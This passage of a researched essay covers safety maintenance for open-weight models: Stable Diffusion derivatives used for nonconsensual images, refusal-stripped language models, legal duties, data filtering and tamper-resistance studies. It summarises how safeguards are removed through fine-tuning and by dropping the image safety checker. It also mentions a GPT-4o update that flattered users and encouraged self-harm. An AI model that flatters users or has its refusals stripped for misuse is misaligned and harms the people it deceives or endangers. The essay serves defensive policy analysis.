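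The new copy quickly became one of the most downloaded image models. Hugging Face showed 2.98 million monthly downloads in January 2025, 3.77 million in late April and 2.36 million in early November. Many of these downloads probably come from programs that fetch the model automatically, so the number of people behind them is much smaller. Still, the withdrawal seems to have changed little except where the model is downloaded from.

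Much of this use is presumably harmless. Version 1.5 is small by current standards, and in 2026 the chip company Qualcomm still offered a version for phones and tablets in *Stable-Diffusion-v1.5*. Companies with products built on the model have good reason to want a stable copy. sd-legacy kept the file available to them, and also to people who wanted it for the reasons that worried Thiel.

### Harm from derivatives

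Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted publicly available models made to produce pictures of real, identifiable people. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The subjects were not all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of the 2,083 such models the researchers examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. The researchers found no sign that the people depicted had consented.

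The researchers did not generate any pictures, so their count covers the available models, not the abusive images made with them. Many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use, but some models may have had other purposes. Some were also built on models other than Stable Diffusion. In the closer examination, 810 of 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives depicted real people, compared with 1,271 of 4,358 derivatives of Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs.

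A later count shows that the old lineage still matters. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found, in data up to May 2026, 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About three quarters were for sexual content, much of which would be legal, and more than a third involved copyrighted characters.

Of the models whose origin was known, 4,812 (22%) came from versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. Nearly all of those must come from version 1, because version 2 has so few derivatives. Another 64% came from SDXL or its descendants, and only 11 models came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. So people who wanted such models accepted upgrades as long as the new version still suited their purpose.

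The images themselves also provide some evidence. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied sexual images made of real people without their consent on one anonymous forum from January to March 2026. An automated detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, which includes SDXL. More than half of the images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities. People used the forum to request such material, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

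Removing a derivative has worked little better than removing the original. In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Cui and colleagues studied the explicit models that forum members shared through one archive. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, yet all were still available. Wang and colleagues found a lower figure, 12%, in a much larger set of archived models. Keeping copies let Lynx and Debian preserve CERN's code, but it also preserves models that their hosts have good reason to delete.

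### Fixes for the old version

Outsiders have produced safety fixes for Stable Diffusion. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, for instance, steers the model away from inappropriate images during generation, and anyone can get the code through diffusers, Hugging Face's free software for running image models. However, the most popular copy of version 1.5 includes none of these fixes. The one-member account that hosts it keeps the model available, but as of November 2025 it had not changed the files since September 2024.

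The copy presumably still includes the safety checker from 2022, since it has the same content as Runway's, but derivatives often lack it. Of the 1,141 complete models in Wang and colleagues' collection (the rest were adapters), only 45 included the checker, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. The makers of these models were advertising prohibited uses, so they had reason to leave the checker out. Ordinary derivatives may well include it more often.

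Even Stability AI's own next version did not reliably include the checker. The evidence is a single user's account in *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum. The user found that version 2.0 could still produce some explicit pictures and that diffusers did not supply a checker for it by default. The user wanted one for a Twitter bot and had to transfer it by hand from version 1.5.

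The old checker is also weak. Wang and colleagues tested it on six derivatives with 34 harmful requests each, and it reacted to only 17% of them. The test was somewhat unfair, because some requests were about violence or drugs and the checker was mainly meant for sexual images. But a newer method, SteerDiff, reacted to 96% and lowered the average harmfulness of the pictures from 3.38 to 2.19 on a 1-to-5 scale.

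Better safeguards exist, and they work at least partly on derivatives whose makers never intended to include them, but it is hard to get anyone to install them. The most promising place to install them may be at the companies that run image models for paying customers, because they control the copies on their own machines. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in their collection offered by two such companies, and recommend that these companies and the hosting sites apply safeguards themselves instead of relying on whoever made the model.

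## Copies with the safeguards removed, and why misuse is not a bug

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a separate program, so leaving it out takes little skill. A language model's main safeguard is usually its training to refuse certain requests, which is stored in the weights. Removing it means changing the weights, and many people do this and publish the results.

The most detailed count of these models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company released in September. It covers files uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the trained refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, an average of 2.4 for each original. The compressed copies matter because the originals often need expensive hardware, while a compressed version may run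 on a laptop.

The people who remove safeguards from models are mostly different from those who make compressed copies of the results. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards, and 61% of them produced only one model. At least 1,011 accounts made compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public. A small group therefore packages much of what many others produce, as Apache's core developers did with webmasters' patches.

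By the three tests of survival, the removal of safeguards is probably one of the best-maintained changes to open-weight models. People published about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after that, when automation had reduced the skill required. The copies come in formats that ordinary users can run. People also repeat the work on new models. Models from Chinese companies were the base for 1% of the uploads in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes to their availability, especially Qwen's. Perplexity and Microsoft, by contrast, don't seem to have repeated their corrections of R1 for the next version. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because R1 is enormous and 41% of the models in the census have only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

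After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. The account had published 936, or 11%, of the compressed copies. 10a Labs reports that copies of these models remain elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses or recommends these models, and found 1,643 applications. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots.

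All these numbers are rough. An AI model sorted the search results in a single pass and rejected 30% of the Hugging Face results as irrelevant. 10a Labs did not check its labels against human judgements or measure how often it was wrong. The census counts repositories, not distinct sets of weights, so a model that someone uploads twice counts twice, but it misses private copies and copies on other websites.

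The 25% needs careful interpretation because every application was counted as either malicious or ambiguous, and none could count as harmless. The applications also averaged only about seven stars each (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark), so most probably have few users. The models themselves may be less compliant than their descriptions suggest. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj, in which models of this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

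### Who benefits from the fix

Webmasters wanted the phf hole closed because it let strangers run commands on their machines. An unrepaired server mainly harmed the person running it, so Apache's developers could publish a fix and expect at least some webmasters to install it out of self-interest.

Someone who wants to use a model for fraud may choose a copy because it lacks a safeguard. Adding the safeguard would make the model less useful to the operator, and leaving it out does the operator no harm. The harm falls on the people they defraud, who have no say in which version is running.

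Time doesn't help much either. An old web server becomes more dangerous to its owner because it has to answer requests from strangers, and more of them learn about its security holes, but an old model on a private computer takes requests only from its owner and works as well as it did when it was downloaded. The owner may eventually want a more capable model, as Stable Diffusion's users did, but can then look for a copy of the new model without safeguards.

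Partial adoption also helps less with safeguards than with security patches. Suppose 1,000 people each run a copy of a program and ten of them intend to misuse it. A security patch that reaches 900 copies protects 900 operators, but a safeguard that reaches only the other 990 copies prevents none of the misuse the ten had planned.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argues that patches to ordinary software make it work better and protect the user, while safety updates to a model often take functions away. People who want those functions have a reason not to update, and sometimes a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses they find. This would also deprive maintainers of the kind of problem reports that Apache relied on, since someone who gets around a safeguard and likes the result is unlikely to report it.

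At least one maker of open-weight models, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, accepts that it can't force anyone to update. Its framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), says that fixes work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, and that there is no guarantee they will.

A server's owner may also not care much about a break-in if the attackers use the server against other people. But the owner still has some reason to repair it, whereas a fraudster has no reason to restore the safeguards on a model that helps with fraud.

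### What makes disclosure work for software

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details later, to give the maker time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this custom suits AI research. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed publishing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared a flood of fake news and fake reviews. Other researchers released similar models and defended this with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

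Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publishing software flaws helps defenders partly because the flaws are fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them without help. A patch also often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads through automatic updates. Where these conditions don't hold, publication can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003, for example, a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

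Shevlane and Dafoe think many kinds of AI misuse resemble the locks. Criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice. This trust is useful, and it can't be patched. Systems that detect artificial speech might help, but companies would have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms. They tentatively conclude that openness has weaker security benefits in AI than in software.

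Their paper is about publishing research, so it applies only indirectly to maintaining models. It is also too optimistic about how software fixes spread, as the many unpatched Ollama servers show. Slow distribution of fixes is therefore a problem for both code and weights.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe draw a more useful distinction between unintended harm and misuse. If a text generator produces racist remarks that nobody wanted, the fault is in the technology, and researchers can fix it there. If somebody uses a good text generator to deceive people, there may be nothing in it to fix, and the defence has to come from outside the generator. By this reasoning, correcting a model that gives a child an adult dose is a bug fix, even though it changes weights and not code. The difficulty with misuse would remain even if weights were as easy to read as source code.

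### Operators who want safe models

Most people who run open-weight models are almost certainly not malicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but it raises concerns about highly motivated people who do. The originals in the census also make up only about 0.1% of all models on Hugging Face, though this figure is rough because the two counts come from different dates.

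Many operators want safeguards. The town library doesn't want its enquiry service to help a reader write threatening letters. The person attempting this misuse is a visitor who can't change the weights, and the library has good reason to install a better safeguard. A community could maintain safeguards for libraries, schools and companies much as it maintains other fixes. This would also help operators who accidentally made their models less safe by fine-tuning them.

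But this reply doesn't cover people who run their own copies. Tse and colleagues divide users into four groups, from ordinary users, who don't modify weights, to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They point out that ordinary users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else. The census describes the same division of labour. Most people's lack of skill is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least for small models. The largest models still require expensive hardware, which limits who can alter them or run them independently.

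People can remove a safeguard without bad intentions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* gives the example of someone who wants to make nude art. Such a user may see removing the safeguard as fixing a fault. Demand can also be commercial. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model without safeguards and sells access to it. Other people then published 73 copies.

### Comparing the risk with what people can already do

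Another reply is that a missing safeguard matters only if the model adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this addition the *marginal risk*. To assess it, an analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence that open models make things worse, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of these steps.

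Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk from using open models to find security holes to be low, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known evidence of attackers succeeding with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an image model fine-tuned on one person made this much easier for someone without any skill.

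Later evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about images. Hawkins and colleagues counted tens of thousands of models made to generate images of real people, which are hard to dismiss as something Photoshop already allowed. The judgement about hacking now looks weaker. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. This is a different task from finding new holes, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating all hacking threats as one. But they also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, which now looks doubtful.

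The result also depends on what the open model is compared with. Closed models are better at hacking, so an open model may appear to add little. But the maker of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, even if its safeguards sometimes fail. No maker can do this to someone who runs a slightly weaker open model at home.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a growing risk, as Tse and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5% over the one before, every release might look acceptable, but the total increase would be 63%:

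```
1.05^10 ≈ 1.63
```

They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and argues that this should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, since several years without a catastrophe are some evidence about the safety of the models released in those years, though only weak evidence about models with new capabilities.

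Marginal risk is mainly useful to maintainers for deciding which safeguards are worth the effort. Restoring refusals to a small model from 2023 will prevent little misuse if people can download a more capable model that doesn't refuse. The safeguards on the most capable open models matter more, but volunteers are least able to afford retraining those models.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, question whether safeguards against misuse belong in a model. In a phishing email, an attacker might ask an employee to open an attached document before a deadline. The text is ordinary, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences where the attack arrives, such as in email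 scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They also listed intimate images of adults made without consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. Makers can still have a model refuse all nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, but refusing to write any email would be hard to justify.

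Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answers that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. This seems right. Stable Diffusion 2 had a smaller share of sexual derivatives than version 1, which suggests that changing the model can matter even when it has no information about its users.

Moving the defence also changes who maintains it. A company that runs an email scanner suffers when phishing messages get through, so it wants the latest version, just as webmasters wanted a server that didn't hang. Volunteers could therefore maintain defences against misuse the way they maintained Apache, if the potential victims run those defences. The same applies to repairing the security holes that an attacker's model might find, which is one reason to give defenders a head start, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.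 According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and released the weights last.

Some victims, however, can't protect themselves by installing an update. A woman whose photograph someone feeds into an image model depends on the websites where the resulting images appear, and on groups such as Stop NCII, a nonprofit that coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for society to become more resilient to their risks. This is sensible, but it leaves people to pay for defences against models they did not publish or alter. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this cost and say the law does not yet have a good way to make developers share it.

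### When a modifier becomes legally responsible

If people who misuse models won't maintain safeguards voluntarily, governments might require someone else to. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, give information to developers who build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains that the European Commission can fine providers who don't comply.

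Someone who changes a model may become a provider too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) bases this reading on the Act's definition of a provider and its statement that a general-purpose model can be modified or fine-tuned into a new one. Neither specifies how large the change must be. The paper cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would exempt minor fine-tuning and written instructions. Under their proposal, substantial changes would include extensive fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and attempts to defeat safeguards.

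That proposal would cover people who deliberately remove safeguards, but it could also cover people who add them. A volunteer who used human feedback to make a model safer would be making a substantial change and might take on a provider's duties. To distinguish adding safeguards from removing them, a rule would have to consider the purpose or effect of a change as well as its method.

A test based on computing power would have the opposite weakness. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing laws with such thresholds base them on the computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, which brings additional duties. If the law counted only the modifier's own computation, a correction the size of Perplexity's would be roughly 450,000 times too small to reach that threshold. Removing safeguards from a small model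 would usually take even less computation. California's law on frontier models has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Even a modifier who counts as a provider may have very few duties under the AI Act. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act's duty to inform downstream developers generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, which an ordinary description page can often provide. A person who removed a small model's safeguards and published it this way could well be exempt. The documentation duties also only require providers to describe a model, so they don't oblige anyone to keep its refusals working.

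Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider had not planned for it in the initial assessment. The original provider must, where relevant, warn the new provider of known limitations. The accuracy duties for high-risk systems won't apply before December 2027, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

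This could give companies a reason to maintain safety, because providers must keep a high-risk system's performance consistent over its lifetime. It could also discourage some repairs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies may adjust a model through its prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can argue the change was not substantial. A company that found a fault in the weights might then work around it instead of fixing it.

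### What hosting sites can do

Hosting sites have more direct control than legislators over what people can easily download. Chae and colleagues suggest that these sites remove or hide models repeatedly linked to misuse, let users report violations, and require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading. They see these measures partly as a substitute for licences, which are hard to enforce. Only 106 of the 500 models they surveyed mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 leaves little legal room for one.

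10a Labs argues that acting against the accounts that make compressed copies would have more effect than acting against the people who produce the originals, because a few accounts do most of the copying. That is plausible in the short term, but much of the copying is automated, so another account could take over. One of the three largest accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only a small share lack safeguards. Closing it would also remove many ordinary copies.

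Takedowns would also not affect existing downloads, and users can move banned models to another site, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to deter casual users. 10a Labs found that the growth in applications followed the availability of models in convenient formats more closely than the number of new uploads, so even a little inconvenience could reduce use.

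Companies that run models for customers can do more about misuse than sites that only store the files, because they can see the requests. A storage site knows who downloaded a model but not what they did with it. Narayanan and Kapoor want a rule that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, must monitor and report misuse. They argue that recognising a malicious customer from hundreds of requests is much easier than training a model to judge each request separately. Hosting companies could also be required to keep their safeguards up to date. Neither requirement would cover people who run a model on their own computers.

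### Safety cards for derivatives

Chae and colleagues also propose a *safety card*, a standard form that would accompany each published model. Nearly all the models they surveyed already had a description page, and 376 of the 500 had some safety information, but it was often too vague to use. A typical page might include a warning that the model could produce harmful content, but no details of what had been tested.

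The new form would have fields for which model a derivative came from, whether its developer had merged it with others, and which other models had supplied training data or feedback. It would also cover what safety training the model had received and whether the developer had repeated the safety tests after making changes, compared the results with the original's, and checked for lost safeguards. Another field would record how much effort it took to get around the safeguards.

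This would help the town library choose between two derivatives of the same model, because it could consider whether each developer had repeated the tests after fine-tuning. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes a related "recipe card" that describes a fine-tuning method, so that the card's claims can cover later models trained the same way. A full outside check of methods like the ones in that paper took minutes to hours of computing.

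Developers would fill in the safety cards themselves, and some might leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites, as well as digital signatures and machine-readable records to keep the information with a model as people copy and modify it. Hosting sites could require a completed card before publishing a model, which would give developers a reason to run the tests but not to fix the problems they found. Someone who had removed the safeguards on purpose could still fill in the card truthfully.

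## Safeguards put into the weights before release

Adapters and filters work only if the person running a model chooses to use them. A safeguard that the maker puts into the weights before release comes with every download, and every derivative starts with it. Most makers train their models to refuse certain requests, but this leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring it out again. Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer, either by keeping the knowledge out of the model or by training the model so that its refusals survive later changes.

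### Removing dangerous text before training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology before this stage would keep a model ignorant of the subject.

They screened the documents in two steps. A simple program searched each one for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which determined whether it was about dangerous biology or only used similar words. The word search cleared about 92% of documents, so the slower classifier had to process only the rest. The screening took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model.

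The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either original or filtered text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. These made up 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and must have included a lot of harmless biology.

The researchers tested the models on public questions about subjects such as virology, which are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. On a version of the test that showed one possible answer at a time, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated subjects.

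The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore any of the knowledge. So the town library could probably train a filtered model on its past replies without undoing the safeguard.

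It is less clear that having to train on 300 million tokens would stop someone who wanted the knowledge back. The training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the public questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material would require more expertise to produce. This argument is reasonable, but one successful team could share its version of the model with everyone.

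Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested models on the questions with and without the summaries. The filtered models lacked facts about biology but could still understand text, so they did well when given the summary. Another defence, added after pretraining, made them worse at using the supplied text, but nothing the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

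A person who can find a dangerous paper can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. However, experts are better than beginners at finding the right paper, and models with expert knowledge may likewise be better at it than models without. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no direct test of this in large models.

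Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour. A model learns a laboratory method from a few documents, but it can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Results vary even for knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and note that makers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes models hard to compare.

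Some makers of specialised biology models already rely on data filtering. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The study was designed to measure how much further training would undo filtering in this kind of model, because nobody had tested this.

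A newer method also uses the documents that a filter removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text, but after every 50 training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, undoing the combined method took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone.

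This twentyfold improvement is promising, especially since it was only threefold in their smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model. The figures are also hard to compare with those in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical writing, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models on factual questions. A model can presumably learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns much medicine.

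### Training refusals to survive later changes

The other approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguard harder to remove. In one method, the maker repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards.

Developers often report that such defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test them, even the best last for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. This is partly because each research group chooses its own tests, so a defence may do well only against the changes its developers expected.

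In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had given extra defences. The tests covered nine kinds of change, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate removal of safeguards. For each combination of model and change, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because a model that agrees to everything but has lost most of its ability is of little use to a criminal.

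Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of change. The original Llama model scored 0.88 in the worst case. The most effective extra defence lowered this by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18%, even before any tampering. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

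Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence withstood the full set of changes while preserving the model's ability. Some did better against a much weaker change, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After being adjusted for this case, one defence reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 for a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for a Llama model. Such defences might therefore help operators who accidentally include a few harmful examples in their training data.

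The study did not test data filtering. It included only a few tests of larger models, but models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as smaller ones. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) likewise found that defences against fine-tuning remain weak because the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

### Passing safety from one model to another

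Building safety into pretraining normally helps only the model being trained. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to pass that safety on to ordinary models by *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

Their teacher was SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers had rewritten risky web pages as safer explanations, refusals or educational articles instead of just deleting them. SafeLM remained safe after fine-tuning but was much less capable than a similar model trained on ordinary text.

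In the distillation, the student writes a reply to a prompt. At each token of the reply, the teacher calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The training therefore corrects replies the student would actually write. Shang and colleagues also trained the student on ordinary instructions to preserve its abilities.

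The experiments used one student of the same size as SafeLM and two larger Llama models. The table compares distillation with ordinary safety training. It shows the average share of harmful requests that each model complied with in four tests, before and after fine-tuning on school maths problems, and its average score on four ability tests.

| Model | Safety method | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Ability |
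|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B | Safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Ordinary | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3B | Ordinary | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3B | Distillation | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 8B | Distillation | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

All the models looked safe before the maths training, so testing only the released version would have missed most of the difference. Distillation reduced the later damage with little loss of ability in the students, but it worked less well for the Llama models. Those models also divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers had to match up the tokens before comparing probabilities. The benefit also depended on training with the student's own replies. When SmolLM2 learned from the teacher's replies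 instead, it complied with 15.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, slightly more than with ordinary safety training.

The benefit was much smaller when the fine-tuning data was harmful. In a separate test, when harmful examples made up 10% of the data, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51.0% of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the version with ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful data the advantage disappeared, although SafeLM itself still complied with only 23.2%. Distillation may therefore protect operators from accidental damage, but it won't do much to stop someone trying to remove the safeguard.

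Shang and colleagues also used one of the *Deep Ignorance* models as a teacher to make a more knowledgeable 7-billion-parameter model forget dangerous biology. After fine-tuning on maths, the student's score on the biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. The score of a model treated instead with a standard method of removing knowledge after training rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. This is weaker evidence than the original study's, because O'Brien and colleagues had tried to restore the knowledge with biology text.

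If the method works with other teachers, one well-funded group could pretrain a small, safe model and volunteers could use it to improve larger ones. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher for their main tests, so it is uncertain whether the method would work with others. Each new student also needs its own training run and the prompts used to make the teacher safe. Training the student would not change its existing derivatives, whereas an adapter can at least be loaded onto them.

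### Dangers discovered after release

Derivatives of a model trained on filtered data also lack the knowledge that the filter removed, much as later versions of Apache inherited the overflow protection in Robert Thau's redesign. But a gap in a filter is much harder to repair than an overflow, which Apache's developers could fix by changing a few lines.

If a filter lets dangerous documents through, the maker has to pretrain the model again to get the full benefit of a better filter. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the earlier estimate of training costs gives:

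```
6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations
```

That is about a thousand times the estimate for Perplexity's correction of R1, even though R1 has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. The new model also would not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

The maker of a closed model can withdraw a version if problems are found after release. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn it from people's computers.

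Some dangers also appear too late for data filtering to prevent. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that its hacking ability developed faster during this training than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security holes, so the company must have expected some improvement. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a well-funded team could have tried similar training on them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what such a team could make it do, and setting a stricter limit on its dangerous abilities than on a closed model's.

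### Releasing in stages

A developer can't take weights back once it publishes them, so it has good reason to learn as much as possible about the model first. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the company that makes the Inkling models, describes a gradual approach. The company first offers the model through its own service, to a small group and then to the public. It can also let people fine-tune the model on its machines without giving them the weights. At each stage, it can watch for misuse, correct the model and cut off users.

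The early-access stage lets defenders look for security holes before attackers can use the model to find them. Hosted fine-tuning lets people build protective tools and can reveal abilities that the original version did not show. Public use through the service can reveal kinds of misuse the testers did not think of. It also lets outsiders report problems while the maker can still correct the weights that everyone will later download.

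Fine-tuning tests are particularly useful because other people can fine-tune the model after release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose maker had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Thinking Machines has since done this with Inkling. The fine-tuned versions complied with harmful requests but gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models, so the company published the weights.

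Tse and colleagues suggest sorting models into three groups by risk. A maker could publish a model's weights if the risk would remain acceptable even with the safeguards removed. It would restrict access to a model with greater but tolerable risks, or release it in stages, and would suspend the release of a model with unacceptable risks. If unacceptable risks were discovered after the weights were public, only defences outside the model would be left.

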